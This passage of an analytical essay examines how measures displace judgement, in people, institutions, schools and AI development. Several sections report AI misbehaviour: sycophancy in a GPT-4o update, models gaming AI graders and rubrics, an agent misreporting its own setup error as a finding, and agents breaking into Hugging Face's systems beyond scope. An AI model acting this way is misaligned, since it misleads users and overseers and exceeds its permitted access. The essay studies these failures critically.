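Later work suggests that surrogation can occur even when pay isn't tied to the measure. A paper titled *Surrogation* reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, and offers support for the theory that keeping the measure and the goal separate takes more mental effort than merging them. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped choose the strategy. A small group of accounting researchers produced much of this research, and these studies mostly extend the 2012 experiments rather than replicate them.

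Gaming can also turn into surrogation. In experiments by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, people whose pay depended on a measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe that it mattered more to the outcome than they had thought. Bentley suggests that they were reducing the discomfort of acting against their own beliefs, and the pattern was indeed stronger in people who like to be consistent.

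Harris and Tayler's main example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted lasting relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by how many products each customer held. Its staff opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. This is an awkward example of surrogation, because an employee who invents an account must know that it isn't a relationship. If anyone at the bank did confuse the two, it was more likely the managers who read the figures.

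Some executives want surrogation. A field study of 27 managers by Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that senior executives designed dashboards of performance figures so that the managers below them would treat the figures as the strategy. Those managers thought this improved their own and their company's performance. They may have been right, since someone running a warehouse may do better by concentrating on late deliveries than by thinking about the company's mission. But their opinion of their own results is weak evidence. The arrangement also works only if someone higher up remembers what the figures leave out.

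### Taking on an institution's values

The applicants who picked law schools by rank may have gone further than confusing a measure with a goal, and taken their goal from the ranking. Nguyen's full definition of value capture covers both people who are still working out their values and people who drop the ones they had. People in either group qualify if they let simplified values take over without adapting them to their own lives, whether or not they adopted them willingly.

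The definition excludes people who use a measure as a proxy while keeping it under review, and people who merely respond to incentives. In the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast conversation *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen contrasts someone who works for money to support a family with someone who has come to care only about money. The first person can still ask whether the job is worth it.

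Capture can be hard to spot from what people say. An academic may sincerely describe their aim as truth and understanding, but judge every article they write by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and it is very close to surrogation. Groups can be captured too. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes how the United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward.

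Nguyen bases his case against value capture on tailoring, an idea he develops from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. People try out a specific goal, notice whether living by it leaves them absorbed or bored and miserable, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of working up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and came home from trips feeling restored.

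An institution's measure has to mean the same thing to thousands of people who know nothing about one another, so nobody can adjust it to suit their own life, for example by changing how a ranking weighs its factors. Nguyen compares accepting such a measure to accepting the licence agreement on a phone, where the only options are yes and no. If he is right, a better measure would not solve the problem, because any measure that works for a large institution has to leave out what is particular to each person.

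The argument is persuasive about careers and hobbies, where goals are partly meant to suit the person who has them. It is much weaker for work that people do for others. A surgeon may find it dreary to keep the infection rate down, but that is no reason to tailor the goal to the surgeon.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen also asks why points are so enjoyable in games and so deadening at work. Crudeness alone can't explain the difference, because the points in a game are just as crude as an institution's measures. He argues that games differ because players can stop, switch to another game or change the rules, and because they usually care about something beyond winning, such as an enjoyable evening with friends. A student, by contrast, can't opt out of having a grade average.

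The book also describes how a measure can remove the experience people would need to question it. Professional tasters score wine without food because the scores would vary too much with the dish. A wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with steak. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers have moved towards big, fruity wines that do well in tastings but react less interestingly to food. Someone who grows up drinking these wines may never learn what wine can do at dinner, and so have no reason to think the scores omit anything.

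### What shared measures are good for

Many people want to be captured by a metric. They sign up to a language app, for example, because they know the points will keep them practising, so it seems odd to call this a loss of control. Nguyen accepts that the trade can be worthwhile, but argues that agreeing to a ready-made value doesn't make it fit. However, the values some people develop for themselves don't fit them either. Someone who adjusts their exercise according to how it feels may do very little of it, and a crude step target could serve them better.

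Shared measures also let large groups act together. In a lightly fictionalised example, Nguyen joins an effort to defend his university's humanities departments from budget cuts. The group wants demands that administrators will understand and later representatives can track, so it settles on 5% more teaching posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour among the staff. Nguyen would also like to push for creative work, but the group has no way to count it. He does not think the group is wrong to leave it out. For goals like cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, he thinks a precise common target is well worth the loss of nuance. He recommends "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others locally or alone, much as countries set some laws nationally and leave others to towns.

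Fairness is another reason to want a measure that ignores context. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter about land in England, which people once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each of his soldiers one hide would have treated them more equally than one who gave each ten acres. But only local people could tell how much land made a hide, so a local official could easily favour his cousin by exaggerating how much he needed. Acres made this kind of favouritism harder because anyone with a measuring chain could check them.

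Applicants with money and lawyers in the family can most easily learn about law schools through visits and conversations, and a published ranking helps everyone else compare schools. But Nguyen argues that people trust numbers too readily, which is unfair to those who can't express what they know in figures. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how much people would abuse their discretion without the numbers.

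Even critics of metrics rarely want to abolish them. Nguyen writes in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from *The Score*, that measures work best for qualities that stay stable across settings, can be counted mechanically and involve no value judgement. Trials of antibiotics are a good example, because the drugs work similarly in most bodies. *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a defence of metrics in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes the historian Jerry Muller as objecting only to "excessive measurement and inappropriate measurement".

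A more basic objection is that value capture may be less common than Nguyen believes. Most of his evidence comes from field studies, where values and incentives are hard to separate. An applicant who chooses the higher-ranked law school may have stopped thinking about what they want, or may have worked out correctly that employers care about rank. The surrogation experiments could separate the two by withdrawing the payment, but researchers can't withdraw a law school's reputation. Even the governments that tried to raise their scores on the Human Development Index may have wanted prestige.

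### Numbers as a defence

The three explanations so far all concern what goes on in someone's mind. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials often prefer numbers to any other justification, even when the numbers are obviously flawed, because outsiders distrust their judgement. These officials can't defend a decision by calling it their best judgement, but if they follow a fixed method of calculation, they can attribute the decision to the numbers. This explanation would apply even to officials who understood perfectly well what a number left out.

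One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. As railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps made its cost-benefit calculations more detailed and more uniform. French state engineers, whose standing was far more secure, also calculated a great deal but kept more room for discretion. These historical cases can't rule out other causes, and some officials surely adopted numbers because they expected better decisions. But Porter's theory explains why an organisation might keep a measure that nobody in it much believes in.

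A decision that follows a number still depends on judgement, but often it is the judgement of whoever set up the calculation, and fewer people will notice it there. Nguyen calls this "objectivity laundering", by analogy with money laundering. In a cost-benefit analysis from 1948, the US National Park Service had to put a value on a tourist's enjoyment of nature, and chose 12.5 cents per visitor per day. Even with flawless arithmetic, the result depended on somebody's opinion of what a day in a national park is worth.

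The discount rate, which converts future benefits into present ones, can hide a judgement in the same way. Suppose spending $1,000 now will bring in $1,100 next year. At a discount rate of 5%, the return is worth about $1,048 today and the project goes ahead. At 20%, it is worth about $917 and the project is rejected. A private firm can base its rate on what it pays to borrow, but people disagree much more about the right rate for a public project whose benefits arrive over many decades.

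### From numbers to the output of AI

Almost none of this evidence comes from people looking at an AI's output. Chang and colleagues' participants saw prices, grades and ratings, and nobody told them that a machine had produced the figures. The closest AI equivalent is a system that scores job applicants, where a manager then weighs each score against an impression from the interview. The same mixture of numbers and words distorted choices in the promotion experiment, so the manager would probably lean towards the score. Knowing that the score came from an AI could strengthen or weaken this effect. Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people follow a machine's output despite other information that shows it is wrong.

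Much of what AI produces is prose, though, so its effect on quantification fixation is uncertain. An AI might describe every applicant's unmeasured qualities in the same clear format, which would make them easier to compare. Chang and colleagues suggest that easier comparison should reduce the fixation, but they have not tested this. An AI could also score every quality, including kindness and originality. That would remove the mixture of numbers and words, but each score would hide a value judgement.

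AI systems can also pass on the gaps in existing measures. The One-U Responsible AI Initiative's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of programs that predict student success and aim to raise graduation rates. These programs don't capture whether students become more curious or creative, because universities don't collect that information.

Porter's argument applies to AI most directly, because "the system recommended it" is the same kind of defence as "the numbers decided". But a cost-benefit table protected officials partly because a hostile outsider could check the sums. If nobody can explain why an AI recommended closing one hospital and not another, the officials who followed it may have very little protection.

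## Does more capable AI make the problem worse?

Fitbits and law-school rankings displaced people's judgement even without AI. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning will strengthen the tendency to pursue measurable goals, possibly until people can no longer correct it.

In his example, someone wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep whichever work, or build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and search for the message it rates highest. Both methods suit any goal that people can check quickly. But trial and error won't work if they want to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Bob might wait ten years for the answer, and even then he wouldn't know what the alternative would have been like. Whoever helps him has to understand why one choice would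 turn out better.

Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference in difficulty, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try, but only for goals where something can score the results. Organisations that pursue measurable goals would then outdo the rest and control more of the world's resources.

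Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, argued that people would notice the early failures and fix them. He imagined an AI that has to lower the crime rate and does it by making the crime report form longer. People soon see through this and stop it, and the AI needs many more rounds to find a method that nobody notices. Hobson thought public outcry would slow the technology enough to keep the damage moderate. Christiano is less confident, because he expects the whole system to become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would have to make repairs by trial and error too, and judge them by something else that is easy to measure. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

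All this describes what might happen if people fail to make AI do what they intend. In the comments, Christiano said he thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### Has this happened before?

In the late 1940s, the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, an efficient way to solve problems such as meeting a list of requirements at the lowest cost. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

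People have often reacted to a powerful new method as Dantzig did, by trying it on everything and dropping it where it gave silly answers. But his experiment was harmless because he read the recommendation before eating anything, and 500 gallons of vinegar was an obvious error. An AI that planned a hospital's meals might produce menus that looked sensible but lacked some nutrient, and the kitchen might follow them automatically. Even then, people could change the system. YouTube's recommendations at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed them to learn from viewers' feedback.

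The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained instead that the essay described the present. He thought measurable goals had been displacing other goals well before machine learning, and that machine learning had then made the problem much worse. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, asked why powerful AI should worsen such an old problem, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not favour goals that are easy to measure, but he was concerned about machine learning as people practise it, which mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works.

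The difficulty with unmeasured goals may last longer than other weaknesses machine learning had in 2019, such as needing huge amounts of data and being poor at working out causes. A more capable AI might learn from less data, but developers who can't tell good advice from bad can't reward the good advice, however capable the AI is.

The most hopeful objection is that AI will also improve human reasoning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought people would naturally use powerful AI for this. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* that Christiano needed to show that the harm would outweigh the benefit. Christiano replied that his claim was about relative influence. At present only people steer the future, but they will come to share that role with automated reasoning that may serve some goals better than others.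 This could happen even if people benefited enormously. Similarly, AI might help a school make better decisions about its pupils' characters, but improve its test preparation so much more that character gets a smaller share of the school's attention.

Ngo also doubted that organisations prosper by chasing measures. For example, he thought a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. In his view, chasing measures helps an organisation only when its fate depends on people who look at those measures. This is much more true of a state school or a research institute than of a bakery, whose customers can judge the bread by tasting it.

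Ngo expected developers to train AI on tasks that give quick feedback and then apply its general reasoning skills to slower ones. Such a system might pursue goals that nobody can score if it were given instructions in words, as people do. Christiano accepted that this might work, but he thought an AI could learn to plan over longer periods than it was trained on without learning to pursue what its training never measured. Both treated the question as open, and anyone can now investigate it by giving current models open-ended work and grading it by hand.

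### When checking costs more than doing

The most developed economic version of the worry is about the people who check AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They expect the cost of automation to fall rapidly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

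| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A short piece of code that must pass tests belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. A twenty-year plan for a city's water supply might soon be in the Runaway Risk Zone, because an AI could write one in minutes but an engineer would need months to check it. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people adopted chatbots and image generators early because they can judge the output in seconds.

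They define the measurability gap as the extent to which machine-readable metrics can capture an AI agent's performance, minus the extent to which people can credibly verify it. As the gap widens, people can verify a smaller share of what the agents do. The rest of the model describes how this affects output. In slightly simplified notation:

effective labour = C^(1−α) × (H + sA)^α

C is people's capacity for steering and checking, their accumulated expertise multiplied by the hours they spend on it. H is the measurable work that people do themselves, A is the agents' work, s is the share of A that people can verify, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

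Suppose α is ½, people do no measurable work themselves, and they can verify 80 of the agents' 100 units of work. If the agents' work quadruples to 400 units and the verified share halves to 40%, verified work doubles to 160 units and effective labour rises by about 41%, but unverified work grows from 20 units to 240. If the checkers' expertise also halved, effective labour would return to its original level.

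Much of this follows from the assumptions. If the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of checking, a widening gap follows almost automatically. Catalini and colleagues also count any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as execution. The checking that remains therefore needs people by definition, but that doesn't determine how much will remain. The most questionable assumption is that unverified work adds nothing to productive capacity and builds up as waste and hidden risk. In practice, plenty of unchecked work is fine, and a firm can learn a lot by checking a random sample.

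Under the model's assumptions, a company that deploys unverified agents keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the risk. Deploying them can therefore be rational for each company even if it is bad for everyone together.

In the model, the capacity to check AI's work could also shrink. Junior staff traditionally become experts by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer people will learn enough to check it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated where people mainly used AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where they used it to assist workers.

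Those figures show fewer young people in training posts, but they don't show that there will be too few experts in fifteen years, because employers might train people differently. Pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators, and Catalini and colleagues think AI could provide similar practice in other professions, perhaps faster than an apprenticeship would. But simulators need funding, whereas trainees used to learn through routine work that paid for itself.

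Some evidence suggests that AI's work gets harder to check as AI improves. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a 2026 test built from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by piecing several sources together. A manager can reject an unusable spreadsheet at a glance, but needs to know the subject to see what is wrong with a plausible one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of tasks. Five months later, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reported that the gaps in AI's abilities were harder to describe because they were no longer mainly about simple errors.

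### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb draw a more optimistic conclusion from similar economics. They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. When something gets cheaper, people usually want more of the things they use with it, so cheaper prediction should increase demand for judgement about what to do with the predictions.

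Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding. A marquee costs £2,000, and they would pay £20,000 to avoid a soaking. They should hire the marquee if the chance of rain is above 10%, which is the cost divided by the loss. A better forecast improves their estimate of the chance of rain, but it doesn't help them judge how much a wet wedding would bother them. If forecasts become cheap enough to use in many more decisions, people will have to make many more judgements of this kind.

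According to Catalini and colleagues, the economists' recent work treats AI as a tool that replaces skill in carrying out a task but makes two human abilities more valuable: noticing possible improvements and working out the best action in an uncertain situation. A fully automated system is at a disadvantage because somebody has to specify its judgements in advance, whereas a person can adapt. Better tools therefore make flexible human judgement more valuable and full automation less likely.

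Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will learn to do both of these things too. They expect the lasting shortage to be in verification. Someone who can recognise good work may be able to supervise one agent, but can't read everything that a hundred agents produce.

They agree with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb more than this suggests, since in both accounts cheap machine work makes some human ability scarcer and more valuable. But a higher value doesn't guarantee a larger supply. If employers cut the jobs in which people acquire judgement, the remaining experts could be very well paid while most organisations did without them. Employers also have to notice that they need judgement before they will pay for it, and they have little reason to notice when the work looks polished and its mistakes are hard to see.

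### Can AI measure more of what matters?

Institutions have often counted work instead of reading it because reading took too long. A university could count an applicant's publications in a minute but would need days to read them. An AI can read thousands of essays and mark each against a rubric that asks, for example, whether the writer dealt fairly with the best opposing argument. This could make a lot of previously unmeasured work measurable. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to keep turning unmeasured things into data. Jan Kulveit, another commenter on Christiano's essay, suggested that human values might be complicated combinations of things that are easy to measure. If so, a rich enough set of measures could represent them fairly well.

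Adding more measures wouldn't remove the danger altogether, because the theorem about omitted features applies even if only one feature is left out. Rubrics can also fail when developers train AI on them. In *Rubric Dropout*, a medical model's answers got worse while its rubric score kept rising. The experiment with an expert's written comments was more encouraging.

Rubrics can mislead even when people use them only to test a finished model. Mercor (2026), a company that sells AI evaluations and training data, had to revise its benchmark of professional tasks because it was giving credit to noncommittal answers. Such an answer would be of little use to a client who asks an accountant whether an expense is deductible.

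Having an AI apply the rubric adds another problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, found that models tended to rate their own output above better human work. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it have similar blind spots, the check will create false confidence. A human examiner could find out how often this happens by reading a sample of the same essays.

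AI graders that were both broad and accurate would save schools and employers from many mistakes, but, like reliable satellite navigation, they would give people little reason to practise the skill themselves.

### Benchmark scores and real work

The AI industry is a good place to test the argument because AI companies depend heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list reasons benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them, as a school might coach a pupil for an entrance exam.

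Mercor's figures for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI created, suggest that the public version has become a poor guide:

| Model | Public benchmark | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The lower scores on the extended version could just mean that its tasks are harder. The change in ranking is more informative, because the model with the lowest score on the public version ranks first on the extended one. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only five models and the figures come from a company that sells evaluations.

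Epoch's researchers used a more laborious method. They gave models their own group's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results as they would an employee's. In October 2026, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the amount of text for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

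Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, 17 points below Fable, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). No model met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. When OpenAI launched Astra that month, it had reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

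The hand-graded tests have weaknesses too. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few could change an average substantially. All the tasks come from one employer, and others may not share its taste in charts. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. That makes sense if the aim is to track what AI can't yet do, but it skews the set towards such work.

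The two rounds also offer some evidence against a permanent barrier to progress on work that has no automatic score. Anthropic's model went from 65% to 82% in less than a month. OpenAI's model scored 65% in both rounds, even though the company reported that the newer model beat its predecessor by five or six points on two benchmarks. Unless the tasks changed a great deal between the rounds, Anthropic improved quickly at this kind of work, while OpenAI improved mainly on benchmarks.

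AI has also improved on other hand-graded work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people compare each AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 raised this to 15.8%. Clients would still reject most of its work, but the increase is evidence against Christiano's argument.

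### Does more code mean more software?

AI has the clearest scores in programming, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Suppose AI lets a company's programmers write three times as much code, but the company makes only 50% more releases. Each release then involves twice as much code as before.

An employer who judged the programmers by the amount of code they wrote would greatly overestimate what AI had achieved. The extra code could still have been useful, since some of it may have fixed old faults or gone into products that weren't ready yet. Downloads would also be an imperfect measure. People have limited time to use software, so total downloads might hardly rise even if every program improved.

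Human judgement might also explain part of the difference. If programmers can write code faster than colleagues can review it, and the colleagues insist on reviewing it, the number of releases will rise more slowly than the amount of code. People would still be using their judgement, which would limit output, and the danger would be that a manager decided the reviewers were the problem.

Scoring pieces of work one at a time can also hide changes across all of them. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment by Ju and Aral in which people working with AI produced 50% more per person, and better text, but their work became much more alike. An editor who graded each piece separately would see the improvement but miss the similarity.

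### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback. The update had good scores, but OpenAI's own testers had doubts about it, and the company had to decide which to act on. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives its account of what went wrong.

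OpenAI trains its models to raise several scores, called reward signals, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new signal was often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

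Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through its standard test sets, including some on behaviour, and the results were generally good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of them specifically reported sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. But some were worried about the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had no test for it in its launch process.

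OpenAI had favourable numbers, but a few people vaguely sensed that something was wrong. It launched the update mainly because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. It also gives the company's first explanation, which was that OpenAI had concentrated too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

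The testers still had the habit and skill of judging, but OpenAI gave their opinions less weight than the numbers when it made its decision. This is some of the most direct evidence that a measure can crowd out judgement at an AI company, because OpenAI itself says it chose this way. But it is only one case, and people know about it because it ended badly. Testers may have had similar misgivings about earlier updates that turned out fine. To find out whether OpenAI should generally trust them, someone would need to compare their comments with the results of every launch, including launches that drew little attention.

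OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative or the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and add tests for sycophancy. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they won't help much with a fault that nobody has thought of. To catch that kind of fault, OpenAI needs people who can say that a model feels wrong before they can explain why, and managers who will sometimes delay a launch on that basis.

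The quick reversal also supports those who expect society to correct its measures. Users could recognise flattery within hours, and OpenAI still had the old model. Correction would be much harder if the harm took years to appear, as it might if an agreeable chatbot slowly made people worse at handling disagreement.

### Is the damage spreading beyond the scores?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) writes that the way companies train AI may be producing what he calls "distorted intelligence". Companies use reinforcement learning to raise measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He blames this for sycophancy, overconfidence and cheating on tests. He also sees signs of it in an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote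 in its reasoning log that this was outside the intended scope, but that the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it.

Acemoglu's more original suggestion is that chasing a score in one field could harm a model's behaviour in others, because developers adjust the whole model each time they train it for coding, law or mathematics. He presents this as a suspicion that nobody can confirm, because the models are too complicated. Researchers should be able to make some progress, though, by training copies of a model on different narrow scores and testing each copy on unrelated work.

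He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work. Confining a model to one field might stop the damage from spreading to others, but it would not necessarily protect that field. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* worked only on law, and its answers still became more lawyerly as they became less accurate.

Models may also perform unevenly without being distorted. In Epoch's tests they did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones, which could be because they improve faster at work with checkable answers. It is hard to say whether the difference is growing, because nobody knows how to convert points on a mathematics benchmark into points on a hand-graded research plan. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% doesn't show that the gap is closing, because scores on the checkable tasks rose too.

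Even if the gap grows, organisations still decide how far scores displace judgement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In the GPT-4o launch, the company chose to give a good A/B test more weight than its testers' unease, and nothing about the model's abilities forced it to.

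## What has happened in schools and universities?

In the early 1990s, a few American states began publishing schools' test results and attaching rewards and penalties to them. Five states had a system of this kind in 1994 and 36 had one in 2000. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended the approach to the whole country. Schools had to raise test scores long before AI arrived, so researchers have had time to follow some of the pupils into work.

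### Did pupils learn as much as the scores suggested?

To find out whether higher scores come from better teaching or from coaching for one test, researchers usually look at a second test in the same subject that schools have little reason to coach for. If scores rise much faster on the test that schools are rewarded for, researchers call the difference score inflation. In the United States, the second test is often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which a sample of pupils in each state takes.

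Texas pupils improved so quickly on the state's own test in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with Texas pupils' results on a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. (A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.) Black and Hispanic pupils were catching up with white pupils in reading on the state test, but not on NAEP. In fourth-grade maths, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the national trend, but the gains on the state test were larger still.

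Older students' results diverged more sharply. Haney reports in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* that between 1994 and 1997 the share passing all three of the state's exit tests rose by 20%, while the share passing all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. A change in who took the college test could account for some of that fall. Kentucky also attached rewards to results on its own test. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers there attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

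Chicago provides the most detailed evidence. From the mid-1990s, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a year. The city also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. The economist Brian Jacob estimated how pupils would have scored without the policy, using their backgrounds, earlier results and the existing trend. By 2000 their scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above his estimate in maths and 0.2 above it in reading. Scores in similar Midwestern cities hardly changed.

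Chicago's pupils also took a state test that carried no penalties, and their progress on it mostly followed its earlier trend. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) concludes that the gains on the high-stakes test came largely from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder.

Jacob's article for general readers, *High Stakes in Chicago* in Education Next, is more cautious. The rewarded test put more weight on computation and the state test more on problem-solving, so even honest teaching could have raised scores on one faster than on the other. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state test once they knew it didn't matter. When Jacob looked at individual questions, he found that the share of correct answers had risen by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. Teachers seem to have concentrated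 on what the test emphasised, and perhaps on what was easiest to teach. But a child who has learned to add fractions has still learned something, even if the improvement doesn't carry over to another test.

Jacob also checked whether pupils were guessing more. In 1994, only 58% of eighth-graders answered every maths question, although the test had no penalty for wrong answers. That rose to nearly 63% by 1998. Guessing explained only a small part of the gains, because pupils also correctly answered a larger share of the questions they attempted.

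Scores were also inflated outside Texas and Chicago. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), Jacob found considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests. For the newest estimate, in *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024. On average, the change in state scores exceeded the change in NAEP scores by 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier studies, which covered fewer states and years, had put the difference at about 0.08. Differences in what the tests cover could produce some of this gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of coaching alone.

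Critics think researchers have been too quick to blame high stakes. *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence thin and criticises one much-cited experiment for not naming the district or the tests it used. A Manhattan Institute report found that results on high-stakes and low-stakes tests correlated at 0.88 on average, which suggests that both identify much the same schools as strong. Year-to-year gains correlated less well, at 0.45 on average, with 0.71 in Florida, 0.17 in Virginia and roughly zero in Chicago.

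The low correlations are weaker evidence of inflation than they look, because short-run changes in test scores are noisy. *Two Watches* estimates that about half of the variation in two-year state trends is error. Two tests with that much error could measure the same improvement and still show changes that correlated at only about 0.5. High correlations don't rule out inflation either. If coaching added ten points to every school's score on one test, the correlation with the other test would stay the same.

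### Which pupils and subjects lost attention?

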